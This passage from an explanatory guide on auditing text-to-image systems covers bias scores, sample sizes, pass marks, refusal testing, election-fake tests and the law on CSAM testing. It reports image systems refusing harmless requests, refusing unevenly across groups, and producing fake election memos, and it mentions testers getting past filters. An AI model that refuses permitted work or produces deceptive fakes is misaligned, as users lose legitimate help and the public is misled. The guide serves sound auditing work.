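The method allows for combinations of gender and ethnicity and doesn't force a face into a category, but its results are hard to describe. The main phrases for one cluster were "Southeast Asian", "Black", "Indigenous" and "Multiracial", with gender either unspecified or male. An auditor can report that 3.1% of the portraits fell into this cluster, but it is unclear what a developer should do with that figure.

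To compare the systems with the US workforce, Luccioni and colleagues had to use gender labels again. They counted the portraits in clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender phrases, although "non-binary" was more common than "woman" in one of these clusters. For the middle fifth of occupations, in which women hold 47.1% of US jobs on average, these clusters contained 32.2% of the portraits from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6.0% of those from DALL-E 2. This shows a large skew, but 32.2% is not the share of portraits in which a viewer would see a woman. The correction formula doesn't apply here because error rates can't be calculated without a correct label for each image.

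The clusters also depend on the models' stereotypes, since they come from images the models generated for words such as "woman". They are useful for finding patterns that fixed categories would hide, but labels are easier to check and dispute when a release decision has a numerical target.

### What the labels leave out

Most of these tools offer only two genders. Luo and colleagues use two because they see no reliable way to recognise a non-binary person from a picture. Free captions don't solve the problem either. When Luccioni and colleagues had a model caption the occupation portraits, 97.66% of the captions contained a gendered word, and none used "non-binary". An auditor can at least let annotators answer "unclear" and report how often they do, so that ambiguous faces aren't counted as men or women without any sign of doubt.

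Discarding images can also distort an audit. If face detection fails more often for one group, that group's share of the remaining images will be wrong. Wei and colleagues replaced every image in which their software found no face. This happened most often for "fearful" people, whom several models drew with their hands over their faces. The rule also removed cartoons.

The auditor can calculate how much the discarded images could affect the result. Suppose that 40 of the 400 engineer images have no usable label and that the labeller finds 108 women in the other 360, again 30%. The share of women in the full set would be 27% if none of the 40 showed a woman and 37% if all of them did. Reporting this range takes one line and shows whether the discarded images could change the verdict.

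Religion, sexual orientation and many disabilities have no reliable visible sign. If labellers counted headscarves or wheelchairs, a model could score higher by drawing stereotypes. The auditor can instead name the attribute in the prompt and examine how the model portrays the person, or whether it refuses to draw one.

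## Sample sizes, bias scores and pass marks

In the running example, an auditor generated 400 pictures of engineers and, after correcting for labelling errors, estimated that 25.3% of them show women. To turn that estimate into a finding, the auditor needs a score for how far it is from the target, a margin of error and a pass mark.

### Four common scores

There is no standard bias score. Luna and colleagues catalogued 38 ways of measuring gender bias in image models, all from papers published between 2023 and 2025. The measures that count people mostly use variations on a few formulas. In the formulas below, pᵢ is the share of group i in the images, qᵢ is its target share, and K is the number of groups.

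The simplest score is the difference from the target, pᵢ − qᵢ. It is the only one of the four that shows whether a group appears too often or too rarely. The total variation distance, with which Mucher and colleagues compared portraits and census data, is half the sum of the sizes of these differences. With two groups, it equals the size of the difference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead:

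KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the images match the target, and it has no upper limit if the images show a group that is almost absent from the target. The fourth score is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which SODA also uses. Divided by log K, it runs from 0, when only one group appears, to 1, when all groups appear equally often. Its target is therefore always equal shares. When the KL divergence uses the same target, it equals log K − H. *T2ISafety* (2025) divides that by log K, so its fairness score is one minus the normalised entropy.

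For the engineers, the scores are as follows, with logarithms to base 2.

| Score | Target: equal shares | Target: 19.3% women |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the share of women | −24.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Total variation distance | 0.247 | 0.060 |
| KL divergence | 0.184 | 0.016 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.816 | Not applicable |

The entropy would also be 0.816 if 25.3% of the engineers were men.

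Auditors should check whether a higher score means more diversity or less. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) reports two diversity scores, one based on KL divergence and one on total variation distance. Under the formulas as printed, a perfectly even set of images scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

### When scores rank models differently

Two bias scores can rank the same models differently. Suppose the people in model A's images are 60% young, 40% middle-aged and 0% elderly, while those in model B's are 70%, 20% and 10%. The target is a third each. Model A looks fairer by total variation distance from the target (0.33 against 0.37, where lower is better), but model B looks fairer by normalised entropy (0.73 against 0.61, where higher is better).

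The scores disagree because model A never draws an elderly person. Total variation distance treats a fall from 10% to 0% like any other ten-point shortfall, whereas entropy falls more and more steeply as a group disappears. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose entropy for this reason in *HoloFair*. Entropy suits an audit mainly concerned with groups vanishing altogether.

Their own results include a real reversal, caused by the choice of prompts. They scored eight models on gender, age and race, generating 20 images for each of 300 neutral prompts and 450 prompts built around nine adjectives such as "successful" and "poor". One score was the geometric mean of the entropies for gender, age and race on the neutral prompts. A combined score also included each model's near-worst result among the adjectives.

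Stable Diffusion XL came first on the neutral prompts, with 0.819, but second to last on the combined score, with 0.484. It dropped largely because its pictures were much less varied for the words "successful" and "aggressive". Flux.1-dev came fifth on the neutral prompts, with 0.686, and first on the combined score, with 0.678.

The gap between these two models is large, but the study's smaller gaps are less reliable, because for four of the eight models the published 5th percentile across the adjectives is higher than the 10th, which is impossible.

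### The engineer result with a margin of error

Another 400 seeds would give a slightly different count. For an observed share p from n images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 30% of 400 images labelled as women, the 95% margin of error is 4.5 points. The error correction divides any difference between observed shares by 0.87, so the margin becomes 5.2 points. The corrected share of 25.3% therefore has a 95% interval of about 20% to 30%.

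This calculation treats the labeller's error rates as known. If the auditor had estimated its error rates by checking the labeller's output on 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, the interval would widen to about 18% to 32%.

The auditor then compares the interval with the band of acceptable shares around the target. The model passes if the whole interval lies inside the band and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses an edge of the band, the result is inconclusive.

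| Target and pass mark | Acceptable shares | Verdict on 20.1% to 30.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, within 5 points | 45% to 55% | Failed |
| Architecture and engineering workers, within 5 points | 14.3% to 24.3% | Not settled |
| Architecture and engineering workers, within 10 points | 9.3% to 29.3% | Not settled |
| Civil engineers, within 10 points | 11.8% to 31.8% | Passed |

The third row counted as a pass earlier, when the example ignored sampling error. In the second row, the estimate of 25.3% lies just outside the band, but the data are also compatible with a share well inside it. If the estimate stayed at 25.3%, the auditor would need about 11,000 images before the interval lay entirely outside the band. It might be more sensible to report "not settled" and use the images for other prompts.

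### Absence of evidence is not a pass

Many audits use an ordinary significance test, which checks whether the data rule out a perfect match with the target. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) goes further and issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the interval for a disparity includes zero. This makes a certificate easier to get with a small sample, because the interval is wider. If an auditor generated only ten engineers and three were women, the interval for the share of women would run from roughly 11% to 60%, even before any correction for labelling errors. That range includes both the workforce figure and an equal share, so the model would be certified as fair against either target.

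*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection in another field, to claims that a shrunken language model is as good as the original. The remedy is equivalence testing, which assumes the gap is too large unless the data show otherwise. The usual version runs two one-sided tests, one for each edge of the band. At the 5% level, a model passes only if its 90% interval lies entirely inside the band. For the engineers, that interval is about 21% to 30%, and the verdicts in the table stay the same.

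In an equivalence test, a larger sample also makes it easier for an acceptable model to pass, because it narrows the confidence interval. By contrast, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that an ordinary test with enough data will flag any gap, however trivial.

The right error rate depends on how the result will be used. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes proving a violation, where false accusations must be rare, from screening, where the priority is noticing problems near the edge of the tolerance band. A developer deciding which prompts to investigate can accept more false alarms than someone publicly accusing a company.

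### How many images an audit needs

Rearranging the formula for the margin gives the number of images needed for a margin of d:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The required sample size, n, is largest when the share is 50%. For a margin of five points, n is then 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 384 images per prompt. Correcting for the errors of the labeller in the example raises this to 384 / 0.87², or about 508. An audit of 43 occupations would need about 16,500 images without the correction and 21,800 with it. Naik and Nushi used 50 images per occupation, which gives a margin of up to 14 points.

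A five-point margin of error is still too wide to show that a model is within five points of its target, because the interval would fit inside that band only if the estimate landed exactly on the target. If the model's true share of women were exactly on target at 19.3%, and the labeller had the same error rates as before, the audit would need about 850 images to give the model an 80% chance of passing. It would need about 1,800 if the true share were two points off target, which is still acceptable.

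Large skews can be detected with far fewer images. If a model draws women 10% of the time and the acceptable range is 45% to 55%, an audit of 25 images would fail it about nine times out of ten. But an audit this small can't show that a model is within the acceptable range.

Small samples can also inflate a score. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the score |m − f| / (m + f), where m and f are the numbers of men and women, averaged over 100 prompts with 20 images each. The score can't be negative, so chance differences don't cancel out, and a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.18 instead of 0. An auditor using such a score should subtract this chance level or compare the result with it.

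Using more seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. Ten thousand images for "a photo of an engineer" would reveal little about "an engineer at a construction site". An auditor who wants to describe how a model depicts engineers in general needs many wordings, and should calculate the margin of error by resampling the prompts as well as the images.

### Testing many prompts

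If a model matches the workforce exactly in all 43 occupations, an auditor who tests each occupation for any difference at the 5% level will still get about two false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴³, or 89%. A critic who ran all 43 tests and published only the significant results could make such a model look biased.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each occupation is tested at a level of about 0.12%. Keeping a five-point margin at that level would take about 1,055 images per occupation, or 45,000 in all. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes a less crude approach for audits of many groups. The auditor resamples the data repeatedly, records the largest error across all the groups each time, and sets the margins from those errors.

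An audit that requires a pass on every prompt can reject a good model. Even a perfect model with an 80% chance of passing each of 43 independent tests would pass them all in fewer than 1 in 10,000 audits. The pass mark therefore has to limit how many prompts may fail or remain unsettled, as well as how far each may be from its target.

### The study of 103 models

In the largest comparison by number of models, *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024, each on 100 random objects with three images per object. They defined bias broadly, as any tendency to add, omit or favour particular content, and did not measure how models depict people.

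They combined three measurements:

B = −[ln D + ln(1 − J) + ln(1 − M)]

A higher B means more bias. D is larger when the unrequested objects in the images are more varied. M is the share of images that a classifier fails to recognise as the requested object. J measures the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in a caption of the image. If someone asks for an apple and the model draws it on a tree, the tree increases J, although few people would call that a bias.

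General-purpose models and models tuned for realistic photographs both averaged −1.60. Models tuned for art averaged −1.16 and those for animation −1.15. The animation models' scores varied widely, so a few extreme ones may account for much of the gap. A model that turns every prompt into an anime character will also score badly here, even though that is what its users want.

Vice and colleagues report that general-purpose models became less biased over time, while art and animation models became more biased. Stable Diffusion fits the first trend only partly. Version 1.4 scored −1.64, version 2.1 scored −1.69 and the large version of 3.5 scored −1.77, but Stable Diffusion XL, released between the last two, scored −1.45. The study does not show whether the models became fairer in how they depict women or ethnic minorities.

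### What BiasIG found

The BiasIG benchmark does measure people. Luo and colleagues ran its 47,040 prompts on eight models and compared the results with world population figures and, for occupations, with US employment statistics. Their implicit bias score covers prompts that leave sex, race and age open:

S = ½ (cos(p, q) + 1)

Here cos(p, q) is the cosine of the angle between the generated shares and the reference shares, treated as vectors. Higher scores mean less bias. Because shares are never negative, the cosine can't fall below 0 and the score can't fall below 50%. A model that drew only men would score 85% against a reference split evenly between men and women. The models' overall scores ranged from 82.35 for PixArt-Σ to 89.32 for Stable Diffusion XL. Because the scale is compressed, a gap of a few points may be substantial.

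A second score measures how often a model draws the sex, race or age that a prompt names. All eight models did poorly on social relationships. For example, they failed to draw an East Asian husband with a White wife but could draw a White husband with an East Asian wife.

Three faster versions of Stable Diffusion XL scored between 85.76 and 87.81, all below the original. Developers made them by distillation, training a faster model to imitate a slower one. A developer who audits the full model but releases a distilled one should therefore audit the distilled one too.

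Luo and colleagues report that one image per prompt gave almost the same results as eight, a difference of 0.97%. This is plausible for an average over thousands of prompts, but for any single prompt, even eight images leave a margin of error of up to 35 percentage points.

They also tested three debiasing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The original model scored 86.64. Fair Diffusion raised the score to 89.18, Finetune Fair Diffusion to 92.29 and PreciseDebias, which rewrites the prompt, to 93.44.

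Luo and colleagues warn that debiasing methods may disturb attributes they don't target, but their evidence comes from ordinary prompts. In SDXL Turbo, women made up 50.9% of the images for "tennis player". Adding a racial term changed this to 56.3% for White players, 40.0% for Black players, 35.3% for East Asian players and 21.9% for South Asian players. A method that adds such terms could therefore balance race while reducing the share of women. Luo and colleagues don't report how often the three methods they tested did this.

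HoloFair shows that a better overall score can hide declines in individual attributes. Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to balance gender, age and race, and its combined score rose from 0.521 to 0.677. For "professional" people, race became more balanced (its score rose from 0.551 to 0.874), but gender and age became less balanced (gender fell from 0.837 to 0.742 and age from 0.464 to 0.306).

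### Do the benchmarks agree?

Stable Diffusion XL, released in 2023, appears in several comparisons.

| Comparison | What it measures | Result for Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Match with real populations | Least biased of eight |
| Chen and colleagues, neutral prompts | Evenness across gender, age and race | Least biased of eight |
| Chen and colleagues, combined score | The same, including loaded adjectives | Seventh of eight |
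| Lyu and colleagues | Balance of men and women, labelled by hand | Most biased of three |
| Vice and colleagues | Objects in the image | More biased than versions 1.4 and 2.1 |

The studies used different prompts, rival models and targets, so these results don't contradict each other. But a developer could quote the first as proof of fairness, and a critic the fourth as proof of bias. Flux.1-dev also has mixed results. It had the best combined score in HoloFair but was consistently among the lowest-rated models for bias in *BAFIS* (2026), which asked people to compare images.

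*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on scenes that leave an attribute such as race or gender open. A vision-language model rated the images from 0 to 5 for stereotyping. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, Qwen-Image 3.39, Stable Diffusion 3 3.22 and Nano Banana 2 3.16. The scores are high partly because the researchers kept only the 1,831 scenes, out of 4,705, in which Qwen-Image's output leaned towards the stereotype. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the requests, so its lower average covers a different set of scenes. When the researchers generated 300 of the kept scenes again with three new seeds, 61.2% leaned towards the stereotype, against 8.7% of 300 rejected scenes.

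The most direct test of agreement between bias tests comes from language models. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) ran ten bias tests on the same ten models. Eight of the tests detected occupational gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was 0.07. When the researchers added six weaker models, several tests became more consistent with themselves, but they still didn't agree with one another. This suggests the tests measure different things, although with so few models the study could have missed weak agreement.

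Nobody appears to have run an equivalent study on image benchmarks, but there is some evidence that their scores reflect what people see. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.51 between a score based on average deviations and people's ratings of bias. This moderate correlation is too weak for the score to replace human judgment about a particular prompt.

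### No justified pass mark yet

None of these benchmarks sets a pass mark for release. Luo and colleagues call their reference figures "practical proxies" rather than universal targets. In other fields, auditors can borrow a limit from existing guidance. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* takes a 5% limit on price gaps from Colorado's insurance regulator and mentions the common rule that one group's rate should be at least 80% of another's. Those limits concern prices and decisions about real people, so there is no obvious reason to apply them to the share of women in a set of pictures.

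The choice of limit can determine the conclusion. Guey and colleagues compared American and Chinese language models and found their average bias equivalent within a margin of 0.1 (p = 0.044). With a margin of 0.08, the same data did not establish equivalence (p = 0.084). They reported both results and described the margin as a judgment call.

Experiments on viewers could provide a better basis for the pass mark. Researchers could show people sets of images of engineers with different shares of women and find the smallest departure from the real share that changes what they believe about the profession. Until such results exist, an auditor can choose a band before the test, explain the choice and publish the interval, so that readers can apply a stricter limit if they prefer one.

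## Testing whether the system produces or blocks harmful images

A safety test measures how often a system produces harmful images and how often it refuses harmless requests. The auditor lists the hazards, writes prompts for each one, sends them through the whole system and labels the responses to calculate both error rates. A request that returns no image counts as a result in a safety test, whereas a bias audit treats it as missing data.

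### Listing the hazards

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for over-refusal, uses nine categories: the privacy of individuals, sensitive information about organisations, copyright, discrimination, self-harm, sexual content, illegal activities, unethical or unsafe actions, and violence. Child sexual abuse material doesn't belong in an ordinary test set, because testing for it needs separate legal arrangements.

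Researchers often take their harm categories from earlier work. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, draws on an older set of prompts about nudity and violence and on research into hateful memes. A list built this way can miss newer dangers, especially images that don't look shocking. *FVH-Bench* (2026) covers some of these, including fabricated evidence, simulated interfaces and images that mimic authorities. A filter that detects only nudity and violence will let a forged government memo through.

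### Writing the prompts

Each hazard needs two sets of prompts: harmful ones, and harmless ones on similar subjects that a clumsy filter might refuse. Cheng and colleagues produced both sets mostly by machine:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turned harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse into requests for pictures. One asks for James Bond's driving record. For violence and discrimination, where the existing questions were too mild, it wrote new prompts.
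2. The same model removed any prompts that it judged harmful. People then checked 100 prompts per category, and in every category they agreed with more than 92% of its "harmless" labels.
3. A program removed near-duplicates and kept the prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, refused most often in eight attempts. This left 4,600 harmless prompts.
4. Gemini rewrote a sample of 1,800 of these as harmful requests, and after further checks 1,785 remained.

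The third step avoids wasting the test on prompts that every system would accept. But because of this step, a system that refuses 20% of the benchmark's prompts won't necessarily refuse 20% of ordinary requests.

In a study of political images around a US presidential election, researchers at Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA) instead used headlines from prominent news outlets, which an automated pipeline turned into prompts. This ties the test to real events, though most users probably don't write prompts that read like headlines.

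### Running the whole system

The same model can behave very differently in different products. When Cheng and colleagues tested DALL-E 3, it refused 18.5% of the harmless prompts through OpenAI's programming interface (API) and 51.7% through ChatGPT. They suspect OpenAI applied stricter filters to the version for the general public. An auditor therefore has to test each product separately.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as a refusal. Some systems return an error message and others a blacked-out picture, and Cheng and colleagues counted both as refusals. Partial refusals are harder to classify. In one election test, the image generator Runway drew the requested scene of someone tampering with mail ballots but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail.

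Rewording prompts can lower the refusal rate but also change what the prompts ask for. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts about illegal activities, and ChatGPT's refusals fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. If a product rewrites users' prompts, the auditor should check that the picture still shows what the user requested.

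Each prompt also needs several attempts. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested requests to alter photographs of people and found that GPT sometimes refused and sometimes accepted the same request. Gemini refused less often and was more consistent.

### Why one error rate misleads

The first five rows below show average results from Cheng and colleagues. The last row is a hypothetical system that never produces an image.

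| System | Harmful prompts that led to a harmful image | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 80.5% | 2.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 42.5% | 29.1% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 37.8% | 35.9% |
| DALL-E 3, through the API | 32.6% | 18.5% |
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 17.5% | 51.7% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |

The useless system in the last row has the best score for harmful images. Stable Diffusion has the best score for refusals because its only filter, a check on the finished picture, blocked very little.

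These systems date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are dated. Cheng and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between safety and usefulness. Across systems and hazards, safer results tended to come with more refusals of harmless prompts (a rank correlation of 0.898). But DALL-E 3 through the API did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both measures, so some of those two systems' errors were avoidable.

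Within these averages, results also varied widely by hazard. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence, yet it produced a harmful image 84.5% of the time when given harmful prompts about individuals' privacy. For illegal activities, it refused more of the harmless prompts (72.5%) than of the harmful ones (58.4%). ChatGPT did the same (74% and 67%), but with only 100 prompts in each set, that gap could be due to chance.

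Some refusals of "harmless" prompts may have been reasonable. In the copyright category, the judges labelled 24.5% of FLUX1.1 Pro's results for supposedly harmless prompts as harmful. Cheng and colleagues had assumed that educational use of copyrighted material was acceptable, but a developer could choose a stricter rule. The auditor should define what counts as harmful before the test, because changing the definition changes both error rates.

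### The Brennan Center's election tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Lawrence Norden, one of its researchers, explained the test's design to Hendrix (2026) in the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team chose false claims that return at every election, such as stuffed ballot boxes and fraudulent mail ballots. It then used 100 prompts to request images and other media that would appear to prove these claims.

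All six image generators produced fake election material in the spring, including realistic pictures of ballots and a supposed government memo, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The researchers reran the image prompts in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company, OpenAI. Two other companies made convincing fakes easier to create.

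| Product | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally produced realistic fakes | Consistently drew cartoons in response to prompts about election fraud |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with no visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
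| The other three | Produced fake election material | Changed little |

OpenAI also closed a gap between two versions of ChatGPT. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a request for a fake Department of Homeland Security memo. In the first round, the slower version required a label marking the memo as fictional, while the faster version would remove it. In October, the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused.

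The tests show that all six products could produce convincing fakes, but give less information about how often this happens. Ahmed compares individual images instead of giving a failure rate for each product. The change at Meta AI concerns a single prompt, and could be due to chance if the system sometimes changes its answer. A fuller test would also check whether ChatGPT still makes realistic pictures for harmless requests, such as a guide to using a ballot drop box.

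NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator spread false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. This result is less favourable to OpenAI than the Brennan Center's, but the Brennan Center used different prompts, mainly about election fraud. Both findings can therefore be true, and "election disinformation" is too broad for a single entry in a hazard list.

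Coverage can also vary by country. Notebookcheck describes a test in which ChatGPT imitated the German news brands Tagesschau and Bild but not the New York Times or the BBC. An audit that tested only American brands would have missed the German imitations.

An auditor also cannot rely on the developer's list of forbidden content. During the Brennan Center's tests, Grok produced a reply stating that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities. An audit that tested only for violations of that policy would have passed fake election images.

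The 2026 results don't show whether generators have become safer since the 2024 election, because an earlier test used different prompts and scoring from the Brennan Center's. *Fake Image Factories*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), tried 40 prompts on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator, and got election disinformation in 41% of cases.

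### Checking the judges against people

In the CCDH test, a picture counted as misleading only if at least two researchers agreed that it looked realistic and had no obvious errors, WHDH, a Boston television station, reported. Larger tests use automated judges. Cheng and colleagues gave three vision-language models both the prompt and the picture, then took a majority vote. The prompt can reveal harm that the picture alone does not, such as when an ordinary portrait is supposed to illustrate someone's private medical history.

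To check such a judge, people label a sample of the same images without seeing its answers. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) describes a check of this kind. Two annotators independently labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.786, and then discussed their disagreements until they had one label for each image. Three automated judges labelled the same images:

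- Stable Diffusion's own safety checker agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of them.
- Unsafe Diffusion, a classifier from earlier research, agreed on 73.5%.
- Moderation API agreed on 89.2%, so the researchers used it for the rest of their study.

Overall agreement can still mislead when harmful images are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 18 harmful images and 49 harmless ones, so the audit reports a failure rate of 6.7% when the real rate is 2%. This judge agrees with people on 94.9% of the images, but a judge that called every image safe would agree on 98% while catching no harmful ones.

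The auditor therefore needs the judge's error rates for harmful and harmless images separately, and can correct the total with the formula used for gender labels. If the judge flags only a few dozen images, people can review all of them, along with a random sample of the rest to look for harm the judge missed.

Refusal detectors need a similar check. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a study of text models, sampled 504 responses, balanced by model, topic and whether a keyword detector had flagged a refusal. The annotators saw only the prompts and responses. One evaluator agreed with all 168 flags and found 3 refusals among the 336 responses the detector hadn't flagged. The detector did very well on text, but a keyword search can't detect a partial refusal like Runway's, where the only evidence is in the picture.

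A vision-language model used as a judge may refuse to answer. *VISTA* (2026) asked six such models to describe people and counted blank answers, safety disclaimers and explicit refusals. Qwen2-VL failed to answer for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people. The figures for Phi-3.5-Vision ranged from 49.1% for Middle Eastern people to 64.7% for Asian people. The other four models failed to answer at most 2.2% of the time. If an audit counted unanswered questions as "safe", using Qwen2-VL or Phi-3.5-Vision as the judge could make harmful images of Asian people look rarer than they are.

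### Comparing refusals between groups

An auditor can check whether a filter treats people differently by changing only the age, gender, ethnicity or disability of the person described in a request and comparing the refusal rates.

Suppose that an auditor writes 500 harmless requests in two versions. In one version the person uses a wheelchair, and in the other the person rides a bicycle, so both prompts add a detail of similar length. The system refuses 45 of the wheelchair versions and 20 of the bicycle versions, or 9% against 4%. In 30 pairs it refuses only the wheelchair version (b), in 5 pairs only the bicycle version (c), and in 15 pairs both. The 95% margin of error for the difference is

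1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With n = 500 pairs, this gives 2.3 percentage points. The gap of 5 points is too large to blame on chance.

This comparison doesn't show which filter is responsible. An auditor who can access the filter for finished images can use a slider to make pairs of harmless pictures that differ in, for instance, apparent skin tone, and send each pair to the filter. If the filter blocks one group more often, the prompt can't be the cause, because this filter received only the pictures. The auditor would still have to check that the slider changed little else.

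A filter should be stricter about some pictures of children than about similar pictures of adults, so equal refusal rates are not always the goal. For harmful requests, a low refusal rate may mean that a group gets less protection. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared text models' responses to harmful requests about different groups. The models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. An auditor should therefore compare groups' refusal rates separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

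*Physiognomy Revisited* provides evidence that image systems treat groups unequally. Requests to edit a photograph were refused more often when they used the word "gay" than when they used "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or White ones.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political prompts about China in simplified Chinese, 66% of those about Taiwan in traditional Chinese, 52% of those about Ukraine in Ukrainian and 50% of those about Russia in Russian. For English-speaking countries, the rate was below 17%. The definition of refusal was strict, since a prompt counted as refused only after up to 25 failed attempts. But the language changed along with the country, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The newer GPT-Image refused no more than 20% of the prompts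 in any category and showed no major skew.

A newer model can still be overcautious about whole subjects. Nano Banana 2, one of the models that Dai and colleagues tested for stereotypes, returned no image for 44.0% of prompts about race, 29.9% of those about religion and 19.0% of those about professions. It refused the prompt "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook" on all three attempts. GPT Image 2 failed to return an image for only 0.3% of requests, so a model can accept such prompts. The prompts for different groups differed in more than the group named, so these figures don't show which groups the filter treats worst.

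Bias audits that discard refusals can miss differences in how often a system refuses prompts about different groups. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of scoring bias on responses from three chat models. Only one model refused any prompts, and on one of the two sets of prompts it refused those about North Koreans 2.15 times as often as those about Americans. None of the seven methods identified this gap, even with refusals included. One method treated refusals as free of bias, which reduced the measured difference between nationalities. Auditors of image systems should publish refusal rates for each group separately from the scores for the images.

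### What zero failures can show

A developer may report that a system produced no harmful images in testing. Suppose that the real failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If a system produces no harmful images in 300 trials, its real failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, using a 95% upper confidence bound. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the bound falls to about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 harmful images in a million similar requests. The bound is about 3/n for n trials without a failure, and a single failure raises it to about 4.7/n.

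The bound applies to each hazard separately. If an audit runs 300 prompts for each of nine hazards and none of the self-harm prompts produces a failure, the bound for self-harm is still 1%, because only 300 of the 2,700 trials tested for it.

The trials must also be independent. If an auditor runs 30 prompts with ten seeds each, and the outcome for a given prompt is the same for every seed, the test counts as only 30 trials, not 300, and the bound is about 10%. The bound also rises if the judge misses harmful images. If it catches a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so with s = 0.9 and 300 trials it rises from 1% to 1.1%.

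Even a correct bound covers only requests like those in the test. People who want forbidden images can look for weak points, and *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) reports that testers still get past leading models' filters. An auditor needs red-teaming as well as a fixed set of prompts to learn how a system holds up against such users.

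## Testing for illegal sexual content without breaking the law

An auditor can count how often a system forges a government memo, but using the same method to test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can break criminal law. If the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image, and may have committed a crime by producing the result that matters most to the audit.

According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the law either blocks companies from testing for child sexual abuse material or exposes them to serious legal risk, so they can't tell when a safeguard fails or whether a repair has worked. The memorandum describes the same problem for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate material. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that studies AI risks, reports in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that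 most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods.

AI-generated child sexual abuse material is already common. In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which implies that still images fell by about a third. These counts include only what the charity's analysts found, so they don't show how much exists.

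The law on direct testing differs from place to place.

| Place | Can a developer run a direct test? | What could make it lawful |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Only at the risk of prosecution | Regulations that protect authorised testers |
| European Union | It depends on the member state | A defence in national criminal law |
| United States | No, whatever the purpose | A change in the law, such as a safe harbour |

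### The British testing defence

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect, and the government does not appear to have published any. Until regulations take effect, section 111 does not protect a developer who runs a direct test.

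The regulations can cover two kinds of work. One is investigating whether somebody made or adapted a tool to produce prohibited material, which would suit examining a suspicious adapter. The other is testing whether a tool can produce such material, which a pre-deployment audit of a general image model requires.

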